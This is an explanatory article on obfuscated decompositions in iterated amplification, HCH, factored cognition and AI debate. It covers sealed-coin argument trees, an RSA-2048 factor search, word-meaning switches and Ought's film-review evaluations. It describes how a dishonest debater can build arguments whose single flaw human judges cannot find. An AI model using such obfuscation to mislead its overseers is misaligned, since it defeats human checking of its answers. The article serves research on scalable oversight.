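# Obfuscated decompositions in iterated amplification and factored cognition

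## Answering a hard question with a tree of small ones

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks too large for any person to do or judge. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current AI system, and combines their answers. The next system learns from the result. Factored cognition is the more general idea of solving a problem by dividing the thinking into small, self-contained pieces, each handled by a worker who does not see the whole. Both rely on small, sound steps adding up to a right answer. In an obfuscated decomposition, the final answer is wrong even though every step looks sound to the worker who handles it, and finding the fault takes about as much effort as checking everything.

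The method grew out of a difficulty in training machine-learning systems, which need some signal of how well they are doing. The rules supply that signal for a game of Go, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither source is available, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can understand enough of such a network to tell whether an AI system is running it well. Judging a system by its results can be slow, and for a new transit system each round of feedback would take about ten years. In practice people use something easy to measure, such as the satisfaction users report, but a system that optimises hard for this measure may learn to manipulate the users.

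A person who cannot judge a whole task may still be able to judge pieces of it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) names two abilities the person needs. The first is splitting the task into smaller ones. For example, "defend these servers and routers" becomes separate questions about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The second is doing the smallest pieces, such as telling whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. With both abilities, people can in principle supply a training signal for the large task without judging it as a whole.

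### One question, ten workers

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained the idea using the example of choosing a holiday. To fill in the details, suppose an American traveller has a week off in February, four weeks from now, with 2,500 dollars to spend and no valid passport. The question is whether to go to Alaska or Bali. The traveller splits it into three subquestions and gives each to a helper, who splits it further.

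| Subquestion | Questions below it, with their answers | Answer passed up |
|---|---|---|
| Which place has weather the traveller would enjoy? | What is February like in each? (Alaska: mostly below freezing. Bali: about 30 °C, often raining.) What weather does the traveller like? (Warm; rain is no bother.) | Bali |
| Which trip fits the budget? | What does each trip cost? (Alaska 1,900 dollars, Bali 2,300.) How much can the traveller spend? (2,500 dollars.) | Both |
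| Can the traveller make each trip in time? | Which trip needs a passport? (Bali.) How soon can a new passport arrive? (In two weeks, by the express service.) | Yes, both |

Each question here, together with the single step of work that answers it, is a *node*, and the person or model that does the work is the *worker*. A node's *decomposition* is the set of subquestions its question is split into. Six of the ten nodes are *leaves*, which need no splitting because the worker can look up or remember the answer. *Recombination* is using the answers to subquestions to answer the question above them, as when the worker on the passport question reads "Bali" and "in two weeks" and concludes "yes, both". The worker at the top recombines the three answers in the right-hand column and settles on Bali without having seen any of the leaves, and the worker who looked up passport times need not have known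 that anybody was planning a holiday.

Choosing a holiday doesn't take ten workers, but the same method is meant to extend to questions that would overwhelm one person, and those need deeper trees. Christiano and colleagues sketch a tree for comparing two transit system designs, in which the question about cost leads to one about maintenance, which in turn leads to a separate estimate for each category of maintenance. Combining the answers also gets harder. Weighing costs now against costs in thirty years requires a value judgement, which can't be looked up at a leaf of the tree.

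### Humans consulting HCH

Paul Christiano described an idealised form of this arrangement in a January 2016 post, republished two years later as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh is then consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. The name is recursive too, since HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano offered HCH as the most precise account available of what a person's considered judgement on a question would be, but admitted that it had plenty of problems. One, which a reader called cousin_it pointed out in the comments, is that many different processes might satisfy such a circular definition, some of them weird.

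The case for trusting HCH, as Barnes put it to Filan, is that every worker in the tree is a human trying to give a good answer, so the tree's answers should serve human purposes. No worker has a separate goal that could covertly shape those answers.

The term *factored cognition* comes from Ought, a research non-profit that set out to learn how much thinking people can break up in this way. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. If you had never studied physics, you couldn't answer a question about supersymmetry in that time. Now suppose that during those fifteen minutes you could delegate up to a hundred tasks to fast copies of yourself, each with fifteen minutes of its own and a hundred assistants too. Two levels down, the tree has up to 10,101 workers, each working for at most fifteen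 minutes.

Ought kept the pieces small partly so that a model could learn from them. If people deliberate in short recorded steps, with little context in each, the records can be used to train a model to take such steps itself. There is also a safety motive. Ought's later primer, also titled *Factored Cognition*, contrasts systems whose reasoning steps people supervise directly with systems that people supervise only by their final results. In the first kind, a harmful answer would have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed one at a time. This offers some reassurance, though steps endorsed individually can still lead to a harmful answer.

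Whether this works for hard questions depends on the *factored cognition hypothesis*, the claim that a large enough tree of this kind can correctly answer the questions people care about. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano supposed that a substantial part of what an AI model knows is backed by an argument, possibly a very long one, in which a human can understand each step. They treated this as roughly the same as saying that a large HCH tree could compute the answer.

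One argument for this kind of delegation is that it is computationally universal. Workers can follow the rules of a programming language one instruction at a time, so a big enough tree can run any program. If a tree fails on a problem, the reason is that its workers, with only minutes each, could not come up with the right program. A tree could well fail this way. A student who solves an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook draws on weeks of slowly formed intuition, and workers in a tree would have to pass all of that understanding to one another in written messages.

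A good decomposition can exist without anyone finding it. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying together any finite list of primes and adding one, which gives a number with a prime factor missing from the list. A schoolchild can check the steps, but a worker who has never seen the proof has no particular reason to add one to a product of primes. Someone checking a finished argument is given the subquestions, while a node in HCH has to think of them. A very large tree can partly make up for this by trying many approaches, which is one reason opinions on the hypothesis differ so much.

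### The training loop

HCH is infinitely large, and even modest finite trees are expensive. Christiano's way around this is to alternate between two operations. *Amplification* makes a worker more capable by letting it delegate subquestions to copies of the current model. *Distillation* trains a single model to give directly the answers that the amplified system gives. Their alternation is iterated amplification, also known as iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA:

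1. A person, H, answers many small questions unaided, and a first model, A₀, learns to imitate those answers.
2. H takes a harder question, splits it, gives each subquestion to a copy of A₀ and recombines what comes back. H and the copies together form the amplified system, Amplify(H, A₀).
3. A second model, A₁, learns to produce the amplified system's answers in one go, without asking any subquestions.
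4. H now delegates to copies of A₁, a third model learns from that, and the cycle repeats: Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

In the holiday example, A₀ can answer the leaf questions. A₁ can answer straight away whether the traveller can make each trip in time. Given the question "Alaska or Bali?" and the traveller's circumstances, A₂ answers "Bali".

The procedure Christiano and colleagues ran differs in some details. Their model starts by answering at random, so at first the person can answer only the easiest questions, without its help. The model learns to copy those answers and becomes useful enough to help the person answer slightly harder questions. To save human effort, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and recombines answers, and takes over most of that work. Their 2018 experiments covered only five toy algorithmic problems and used a hand-coded program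 in place of the person, so they didn't test whether people can split up messy real questions.

The loop is attractive because it could match a tree too large for anyone to run. If every node asks k subquestions, a tree of depth n contains 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ nodes. With two subquestions per node and a depth of 99, that comes to about 10³⁰ workers. If each distillation were perfect, 99 rounds of the loop would produce a model that answers as the tree would, and no person would have to coordinate more than two copies at a time. Christiano and colleagues note that the team of copies in each round need not be efficient either, since even a ten per cent improvement over a single copy gives the next model something to learn from. But distillation is never perfect, and this calculation leaves out what happens to mistakes along the way.

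### What "the tree" refers to

People discussing these schemes often use "the tree" to mean different things, so it is easy to apply a claim about one to another for which it is false.

HCH is a theoretical definition that nobody runs, and it has no limit on computation, so its abilities can be absurd. *A guide to iterated amplification and debate* gives the example of chess. An HCH tree can play perfectly by giving every possible continuation of the game to some copy of the human, but a model trained by IDA cannot. The factored cognition hypothesis is a claim about what an ideal tree, or a very large one, would answer.

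An executed tree is one that people or models have actually worked through. It has a fixed number of nodes, its workers get tired or run out of time, and it leaves a record that can be read later. Running one with people is awkward. Barnes told Filan that a tree of 30 nodes needs 30 different people, because someone who has worked on one node brings context to the next that the scheme is supposed to withhold.

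A distilled model is a single network that replaces a tree nobody has run. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, it "approximates" an exponentially large team of copies of H. They also make clear that training discards the decomposition. Each round of the loop splits questions one level down, and the new model learns from pairs of question and final answer. It may well learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole, which they consider an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient.

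An inspector looking for a mistake in an executed tree can find the step that went wrong by reading the record, given time to read enough of it. A distilled model leaves no deep record, but the inspector can build a tree afterwards by asking the model how it would answer the subquestions, then their subquestions, and so on. That tree shows whether the answer has support, but not how the model arrived at it.

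### Debate, and a fault that nobody could find

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced *debate*, a related proposal that explores far less of the tree. Two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Asked where to go on holiday, one system says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge has heard nothing about prices or rain, but if Bali had a worse problem than the passport, an able opponent would have mentioned it. The debate follows one path down the tree of possible arguments, and because both sides choose that path as well as they can, it counts as evidence about the whole tree. This depends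 on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as an empirical claim.

Barnes and Christiano tested that claim with human debaters, who argued over physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. They found several ways to cheat, such as giving evasive answers and changing the meaning of words between rounds, and they changed the rules to prevent them. But a dishonest debater could still often build what they called an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step fails, so the honest one can only object that each step has some small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can make the same objection to a long argument that is correct, and the judge has little basis for telling the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano reported in December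 2020 that they had no fix, and that the problem might limit IDA as well as debate.

It is less obvious why IDA should suffer from this problem, or whether a flaw can be as hard to find in a tree where every worker is trying to help. A dishonest debater wins by building a bad argument, but there is nothing to win in an amplified system. Christiano and colleagues, comparing the two schemes, point out that amplification gives each subquestion to an independent copy of the model, while debate gives it to a debater with an answer to defend. The copy has no stake in the tree's final answer.

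## What makes a decomposition obfuscated

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post raised this doubt in the comments, asking how obfuscated arguments could be an important problem for IDA. Barnes replied that in IDA, the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. A tree built on such a decomposition can get the wrong answer and still look like a tree built on a good one. People can't always tell the two apart without expanding and checking every node.

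Barnes planned a longer post on the subject, but it seems never to have appeared. A later reader could not find it in her post history, and none of the posts listed as linking back to the original, as of July 2026, has a title that fits. Barnes had stopped working on debate by the time of the interview with Filan (2021).

The short argument leaves open how a model responds to a question it can't answer. The model might admit that it can't, or give an answer so obviously wrong that the worker above rejects it, and neither would do much harm. The problem is a wrong answer that nobody has a reason to doubt. Four conditions together describe that case.

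### Four conditions

A decomposition is obfuscated, for a particular set of workers with a particular budget for checking, if all of the following hold:

1. The answer at the top of the tree is wrong.
2. Every step passes local inspection. A worker who looks at one node, seeing its question, the answers from directly below and the answer it sends up, finds nothing to object to.
3. Nobody can find the fault within the budget, because every method of searching open to the workers costs about as much as unpacking the whole tree.
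4. No outward mark separates the tree from an honest one. People would see the same sort of questions, the same length and the same confidence in a tree whose answer is right.

Every step can pass inspection even when unpacking the tree would expose the fault, because workers check only whether each answer is plausible. They can do this in a few minutes, and they are right to accept an answer that is very probably true. Establishing that it is true may take hours or a whole further tree of subquestions. The fault is in one of the rare answers that are plausible but false.

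The search condition separates an obfuscated tree from one that is merely large. A 2024 post on the theory of debate, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, models the difference. To illustrate its model with numbers, a computation might have 1,000 large steps, each of which expands into 1,000 small steps that a person can judge. Writing everything out takes a million small steps, but if somebody knows which large step is wrong, the checker needs only the list of large steps and the expansion of that one, about 2,000 steps in all. The post represents an AI system's knowledge as a set of shortcuts that return yes, no or "I don't know" for each large step. In the worst case they return "I don't know" every time, while the answers written down are all correct except one. The checker then has to expand all 1,000 large steps into a million small ones.

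Obfuscation therefore depends on who is checking the tree as well as on the tree itself. The ten-node holiday tree can't be obfuscated for anyone with time to check ten nodes. A team of generalists might fail to find the error in a million-node tree about fluid dynamics, while a physicist could see within a minute which branch to distrust.

The condition about outward marks is needed because a bad tree is harmless if people can recognise it. If all obfuscated trees had a visible feature that honest trees lacked, people could reject every tree with that feature without losing any honest ones.

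### A false claim spread over a million leaves

In an appendix, Barnes and Christiano give a recipe from formal logic that meets the first three conditions exactly. They present it as a way to argue for a false claim, but the logic is the same if everyone involved is sincere.

Let F be a false claim. Pick another claim, A, that is as likely to be true as false as far as anyone knows. For instance, A might be that a coin in a sealed box landed heads. F follows from these two claims taken together:

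- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

The arrow means "if … then" in the logical sense, so A ⇒ F is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, claim (2) is false if the coin landed heads, and claim (1) is false if it landed tails. Exactly one of the claims is false, and nobody can tell which without opening the box.

Now split each claim again, using two more sealed coins, B and C:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
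- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Both pairs follow one pattern. Each supports a claim X with the help of a coin Y by asserting "Y ⇒ X" and "(Y ⇒ X) ⇒ X", which together imply X. The first is equivalent to "X is true or Y is false", and the second to "X is true or Y is true". Both hold if X is true, but if X is false, they reduce to "Y is false" and "Y is true", so one of them must be wrong, and which one depends on the coin.

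| How the coins landed | The only false leaf | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A tails, B heads | (1.1) B ⇒ A | 1/4 |
| A tails, B tails | (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | 1/4 |
| A heads, C heads | (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | 1/4 |
| A heads, C tails | (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | 1/4 |

A worker judging one of these four leaves with the boxes closed should think it 75% likely to be true. Each further round splits every true claim into two true claims, and the one false claim into a true one and a false one. After 20 levels the tree has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves, exactly one of which is false, so a worker who accepts a leaf has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The answer at the top is still false, even though every recombination is logically valid.

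Opening twenty boxes would be enough to find the false leaf. The first coin shows which half of the tree contains it, the second shows which half of that half, and so on down to a single leaf. Debate was meant to make this search possible by having the debaters supply the right choice at each fork. With the boxes closed, every choice is a guess, and twenty guesses have about a one in a million chance of reaching the false leaf.

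The recipe also works for a true claim if the top split uses the same pattern as the later ones, with "A ⇒ F" and "(A ⇒ F) ⇒ F". All the leaves are then true. Two trees can therefore have the same shape and wording, except for the claim at the top, while one supports a true claim and the other supports a false claim through one false leaf in a million. Both would seem strange to a human reader, because people don't support serious claims with statements about coins in boxes.

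### What a spot check can find

An inspector who can't check a million leaves might check a random sample. Whether this helps depends almost entirely on how many leaves are false.

If one leaf out of N is false, checking n of them finds it with probability n/N. For 1,000 checks in the 20-level tree, that is 1,000/1,048,576, or about 0.1%. If a fraction f of the leaves is false, n checks find at least one false leaf with probability about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1% of leaves false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding one, almost regardless of the tree's size.

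| Leaves checked | Chance of finding a fault if one leaf in 1,048,576 is false | Chance if 1% of leaves are false |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.03% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.996% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | practically certain |
| 996,000 | 95% | practically certain |

So a clean sample can be strong evidence or almost none. Suppose an inspector initially thinks a tree is equally likely to be entirely sound or to have one false leaf. After 1,000 checks without a fault, the probability that the tree is sound rises from 50% to 50.02%. If the alternative were instead a tree with 1% of its leaves false, the same clean sample would favour the sound tree by about 23,000 to one.

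These figures assume that a check always shows correctly whether a leaf is true, but real checkers also reject some true leaves. If they wrongly reject 1% of them, checking every leaf of the 20-level tree produces about 10,500 rejections, of which at most one is correct. Barnes and Christiano met a small-scale version of this problem in their physics debates. In two honest argument trees they wrote out, the debaters' largest disagreement on any leaf was roughly 100% versus 96% confidence. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

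### A million honest searches for a factor

The coin example is easy to follow but unlike any real question. Barnes and Christiano's other illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a challenge. It is the product of two large primes that nobody knows. A dishonest debater argues that the number has no prime factors, because there are none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but reliably saying which one would amount to being able to factor the number.

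The same split can go wrong even when everyone is trying to help. Suppose a worker is asked, "Does this number have any prime factors other than itself?" If it does, the smallest is no larger than the number's square root, which is about 1.6 × 10³⁰⁸. The worker divides the numbers up to that point into a million equal ranges and asks a million helpers to search one each. Every helper tries as many candidates as time allows, finds no factor and truthfully reports that. The worker gets a million noes and concludes that the number is prime.

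All but one of those "no" answers are correct. The remaining range did contain a factor, but even a helper who tried a trillion candidates would have had more than 10³⁰² left to try. Whether that range contains a factor is what Barnes meant by a question that the model doesn't know how to answer. The helper found no factor and wrongly reported up the tree that there was none. Replying "I can't search this range" would have prevented the mistake.

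But "no" was a reasonable reply, because even someone who knew that a factor existed would give any one range only about a one-in-a-million chance of containing it. The helpers could have reported that small doubt along with their answers. If the worker at the top had then multiplied the million probabilities as though they were independent, the worker would have got a 37% chance that the number is prime, which doesn't support a firm conclusion. Unfortunately, a sound argument with a million steps would also come out at 37% if its workers had the same tiny doubt about each step.

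The question about RSA-2048 also has a good decomposition. Some tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. One worker can run such a test in a moment, and others can check the proof that the test is reliable. The search by ranges went wrong because the worker at the top didn't know about this short, sound method.

Barnes and Christiano say they don't expect this example to cause trouble in a real debate, because the bad argument is too easy to recognise. A short proof about a primality test looks different from a hopeless search for factors. Somebody who knows number theory can explain that a mistake in the proof would be easy to find, so failing to find one is good evidence that the proof is sound, whereas failing to find a factor is evidence of almost nothing. People could learn to reject any argument like the factor search on sight. The factoring tree therefore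 meets the first three conditions but not the requirement that it look like an honest tree.

The example also requires that RSA-2048 has not been factored. This is still true in December 2026, although AI has helped to factor smaller numbers of the same type. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the two prime factors of an 896-bit number, which Weis found in September with Anthropic's model Claude. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such records, listed this as the largest number publicly factored as of 1 December, and estimated that RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times harder to factor by the same general method. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without saying which parts. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026),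 two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that this research had not broken RSA-2048. If RSA-2048 is ever factored, the example could use another search that is too long to finish.

### Trees that look honest

Showing that a tree can meet all four conditions at once is harder. Barnes and Christiano thought they had examples in argument trees from their physics debates about melting icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in these trees except by checking every node. At the early forks, they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake.

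They considered two features that might distinguish obfuscated trees from honest ones. The first is that the argument doesn't match the way its author came to hold the belief, but this is also true of honest experts writing for lay readers. A physicist may see the answer at once from long practice with similar problems, then have to build a quite different argument from steps a beginner can follow. The second is that obfuscated arguments are long and complicated, and an error in any one of many steps could invalidate them. The honest trees were similar. Two of them already had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree written out, and another had more than 20 nodes but had reached a leaf on only one branch.

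This is thin evidence. Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not robustly shown by experiment that the trick works. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". Barnes also thought that experience might help a debater in a familiar field. In mechanics, she could notice that an argument looked suspicious because using energy is usually simpler, but she would have had no such instinct in quantum physics. The people who wrote the bad trees also did so deliberately. Their examples make it plausible that a flaw in a natural-sounding tree can be hard to find, but they don't show that such a tree would turn up in a system where everyone is trying to help.

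The history of mathematics gives some reason to think it could happen. Barnes and Christiano mention incorrect proofs that people believed for years. A famous one is Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the gap. Kempe wasn't trying to fool anyone, and mathematicians accepted the proof because it looked like a good one. However, it was short enough to check completely, so its readers missed a fault they could have found. In a tree of a million nodes, most nodes would never have a second reader.

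### Other ways for a tree to fail

Many trees give wrong answers without being obfuscated. In the holiday tree, the worker who looks up passport times might land on an out-of-date page and answer "two weeks" when the true figure is six. The traveller then books Bali and can't go. A second team, given the same question, says that the traveller can't make the trip to Bali in time. Comparing the two teams' answers at each level leads first to the passport branch and then to the wrong leaf. In a binary tree with a million leaves, this would take about twenty comparisons. So a single wrong leaf doesn't make even a huge tree obfuscated if somebody else would have got that leaf right. The comparison fails when the second team is just as ignorant as the first, as it would be with the sealed coins.

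A bad split can also be visible. For example, the worker at the top might choose between a holiday in Alaska and one in Bali by asking only which has more hours of daylight in February. The answer is correct, but it is a poor reason for choosing a holiday, and anyone who looks at the top node can see that without checking any other node.

Some problems may have no useful decomposition. Barnes explained to Filan that a model may know something only because a rule of thumb worked well on the data it learned from. If no series of small reasoning steps leads to the same knowledge, the factored cognition hypothesis fails for that question, and inspecting trees more carefully won't help. With an obfuscated decomposition, by contrast, a good tree may well exist, as it does for RSA-2048.

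In practice one problem can turn into the other. Someone might try to justify the rule of thumb by asking how well it worked on each half of the training data, then splitting each half again. This decomposition is good in principle, but Barnes pointed out that a reasonably efficient model won't have retained the details of how the rule did on each part of its training data. The model would then be unable to answer the subquestions from memory, and if it gave plausible answers anyway, the whole tree could look sound.

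### Small trees and robust trees

The coin tree and the search for factors are both *conjunctive*, meaning that the final answer is right only if every node is right. In a *robust* tree, the final answer stays right unless many nodes are wrong. The same leaves can belong to either kind, depending on the question at the top. Suppose a million workers each read one line of a network's logs and report whether it looks suspicious. If the question is whether fewer than 5% of the lines are suspicious, and the true figure is 2%, the final answer can still be right after thousands of mistakes. If the question is whether the logs contain any trace of an intruder, a single missed line can make the answer wrong.

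The number of leaves that would have to be wrong to overturn the answer determines how much checking is enough. If that number is at least a fraction f of all the leaves, then about 3/f random checks that find no fault give 95% confidence that the answer stands. That means 300 checks for f = 1% and about 3,000 for f = 0.1%, however large the tree is. As the number falls towards one, the sample needed grows to nearly the whole tree.

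No tree is robust at the very top, since a mistake in the last recombination spoils the final answer even if every leaf answer is correct. This is easy to deal with because the top ten levels of a binary tree contain only 1,023 nodes, so an inspector can check all of them and sample from the levels below.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would have exposed its flaws. The argument must be either small enough for the search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. How small it must be depends on who checks it. They point out that anyone with enough computing power to check every step doesn't need a clever scheme, because they could write out the whole argument and run a model over it that has learned to judge steps as a human would. This might be manageable for a million leaves, but each further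 level doubles the work, and a tree with 60 levels has about 10¹⁸ leaves.

This weakens the main attraction of IDA. Ninety-nine rounds of the training loop were supposed to produce a model that could stand in for a tree of 10³⁰ workers, which nobody could run or check. Barnes and Christiano conclude that arguments may have to be small relative to the computation used in training. A tree that met this limit could still be far too large for an unaided person to follow, so IDA would keep some of its value. But researchers couldn't rely on it for exponentially large trees unless those trees were robust.

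Barnes and Christiano doubted that building only robust trees would be enough, because they believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either small or robust. They didn't survey any decisions, and the share that can't be justified this way probably varies a lot between fields. A cost comparison of two transit systems adds up many estimates, and unless the totals are close, a few bad estimates won't change which system is cheaper. Whether a large program is free of security holes is a conjunctive question, since a single hole makes the answer no. A rule against trusting large conjunctive trees would exclude the obfuscated ones, but it would also reject a correct demonstration that the program is safe.

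## Faults that a worker with little context cannot see

In the tree of sealed coins, one leaf was false, and anyone who opened the right boxes could have found it. A tree can also give a wrong answer when every leaf is true. Suppose a worker wants to count the prime numbers up to 10 and splits the range in half. One helper counts the primes between 0 and 5, finds 2, 3 and 5, and answers "three". Another counts the primes between 5 and 10, finds 5 and 7, and answers "two". The worker adds these and gets five instead of four, because both helpers counted the number 5.

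Each helper's answer is correct on an ordinary reading of "between". If both had left out the end points, the total would have been three, which is also wrong. The fault is in how the two answers combine, and nobody can see it without knowing how both helpers read the word. In *Writeup*, an account of their debate research in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues use a similar count to show how a dishonest debater can exploit a vague word. Two honest helpers who don't communicate can produce the same wrong total by accident.

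### An iceberg with a bubble in it

A harder case in the physics debates was what happens to the water level in a tub when a floating iceberg with a large air bubble inside it melts. If we ignore the tiny weight of the air, the level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight in water and the ice melts into that much water.

One debater wrongly argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If the tub is full to the brim, the ice weighs 900 kilograms and the bubble takes up 200 litres, all of it below the waterline, then the iceberg displaces 900 litres, made up of 700 litres of submerged ice and 200 litres of air. When water replaces the air, the ice sinks until 900 litres of it are under water. The total displacement is still 900 litres, so nothing spills.

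| What "the iceberg" means | "The iceberg's displacement increases" | "If its displacement increases, the tub overflows" |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | True (from 700 to 900 litres) | False |
| The ice and the air inside it | False (900 litres throughout) | True |

The argument needs both statements to be true, but no single meaning makes them both true. Whichever statement the opponent attacked, the debater switched to the meaning that made it true.

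In a tree of workers, a word's meaning can switch without anyone intending it. One worker gets the question "When the air escapes, does the iceberg's displacement increase?", takes "displacement" to refer to the ice alone, and says yes. Another gets "If an iceberg's displacement increases, does a full tub overflow?", takes it to refer to everything below the waterline, and also says yes. The worker above them combines the two answers in a valid step and concludes that the tub will overflow. Barnes explained to Filan that each reading is natural in its own context, and that the conflict is between two contexts the judge doesn't see together.

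The worker at the top is at fault for asking unclear questions, but the questions don't look unclear. Writing "the iceberg (ice only)" helps only if somebody already suspects that "iceberg" is ambiguous. Barnes and colleagues found several more ways to read "the displacement due to the iceberg". It can mean the space the submerged ice takes up or the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. "Weight" can mean mass times gravity or the net downward force, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air also holds the iceberg up a little. The displacement might even be of air instead of water. Any of these choices can decide whether a statement is correct, and the debaters had 250 characters to make an argument. Debaters can at least cross-examine each other about what they meant, whereas workers in a tree have no opponent with a reason to ask.

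Definitions also stop helping when what a worker has to describe is too big for a message. Suppose one worker reads a company's accounts for the first half of the year and correctly reports that it had 50,000 dollars at the end of June. Another worker hears that a company has 50,000 dollars and 40,000 dollars of bills due in July, and concludes that it can pay them. But 30,000 dollars of the money is in a deposit that the company can't touch until December. A balance of 50,000 dollars fits many different states of the accounts, and the second worker assumed one in which enough of the money was available to pay the bills.

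Barnes and colleagues formalize this with a computation that runs for 2ⁿ steps and has more in its memory than the judge could read. A debater briefly describes the memory at the start, in the middle and at the end. Exponentially many states may fit the middle description and agree with the start, and exponentially many may fit it and agree with the end, but no state that fits it agrees with both. Each half of the computation then looks fine by itself, and the honest debater can't find which half contains the error with any reasonable number of questions.

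Methods that would catch a single false leaf miss faults of this kind. Inspectors who each see only one node can check the entire tree and find nothing, because every answer is right as its worker understood the question. A second team answering the same questions doesn't help if it reads them in the same natural way. An inspector who samples nodes at random and remembers them all can find the fault only if the sample includes both conflicting nodes. In a tree of 1,000 nodes, a sample of 100 has a 10% chance of including any particular node but only about a 1% chance of including a particular pair.

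### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought studied how well people judge arguments piece by piece. At first it asked participants to split up questions and answer them, but in 2019 it switched to *factored evaluation*, in which participants split up the job of judging someone else's answer. Ought explained that October that splitting up interesting tasks took extremely large trees of subtasks, and that checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

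The evaluation trees also grew. Judges who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between two experts' answers to a question about an album review, knowing that one expert was malicious. They could ask up to six questions, and a new judge faced the same kind of choice for each one. One tree reached 42 subquestions and 195 assignments. Twenty-two people worked on it for more than two months without settling the top-level question.

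Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020) used much smaller trees, which experts wrote in advance. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. Whether or not they believed the claim, they then built a tree to support it, made up of subclaims and short supporting quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes that counted against each step.

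The judges had not read the review, and each judgment covered one step. Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step. Ought then applied a weakest-link rule, which made the trees conjunctive because a tree passed only if the combined estimate for every step was above some threshold.

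The analysis covers 2,722 judgments of 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Each full tree had two levels and about four steps, but some of the judgments were of simpler versions. Judges who saw only the main claim, with no evidence, gave a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims, so they weren't relying on what they already knew about the films.

The results depend heavily on how the estimates for a step are combined. The median is one option. The 25th percentile, the value that a quarter of the estimates fall below, is stricter, and the 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate any judge gave. In this table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

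| Estimate used for each step | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Ought chose the settings in the top row after seeing the data, to get as much recall as possible with precision above 80%. The precision of 0.91 comes from only eleven accepted claims, ten of which were true, and accepting one more false claim would have lowered it to 0.83. With the other settings, precision is 0.60, compared with 0.49 for accepting every claim without reading anything.

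Still, the judges caught some bad arguments. Nine of the trees for false claims had a step that scored below 25% at the 25th percentile, compared with only one of the trees for true claims. The other trees for false claims had no step that scored so low. Judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate for most steps was above 50% even where the expert thought the claim was false.

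Ought reviewed the mistakes made with the settings in the middle row and counted nine false claims that had passed (a precision of 0.60 implies eight). In eight of the nine, the judges did not notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. Individual steps were also too complicated in eight cases, mostly the same ones.

One of these claims was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims said that the reviewer emphasised the film's political reading of Chinese history and its criticism of Chinese communism, described the political controversy over it, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. None of them says that the politics were the reason for the excitement, although together they seem to cover the whole claim. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.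 The second expert knew this but could not tell the judges, because rebuttals had to be quotes and an expert cannot quote what a review leaves out.

A very careful judge could have spotted that gap without opening the review, because the subclaims don't fully establish the claim. In another tree, even a perfect judge would have gone wrong. The claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Those quotes alone make the claim more likely than not. But the reviewer meant immature adults, and the review mentions, for example, that one of them is a college graduate.

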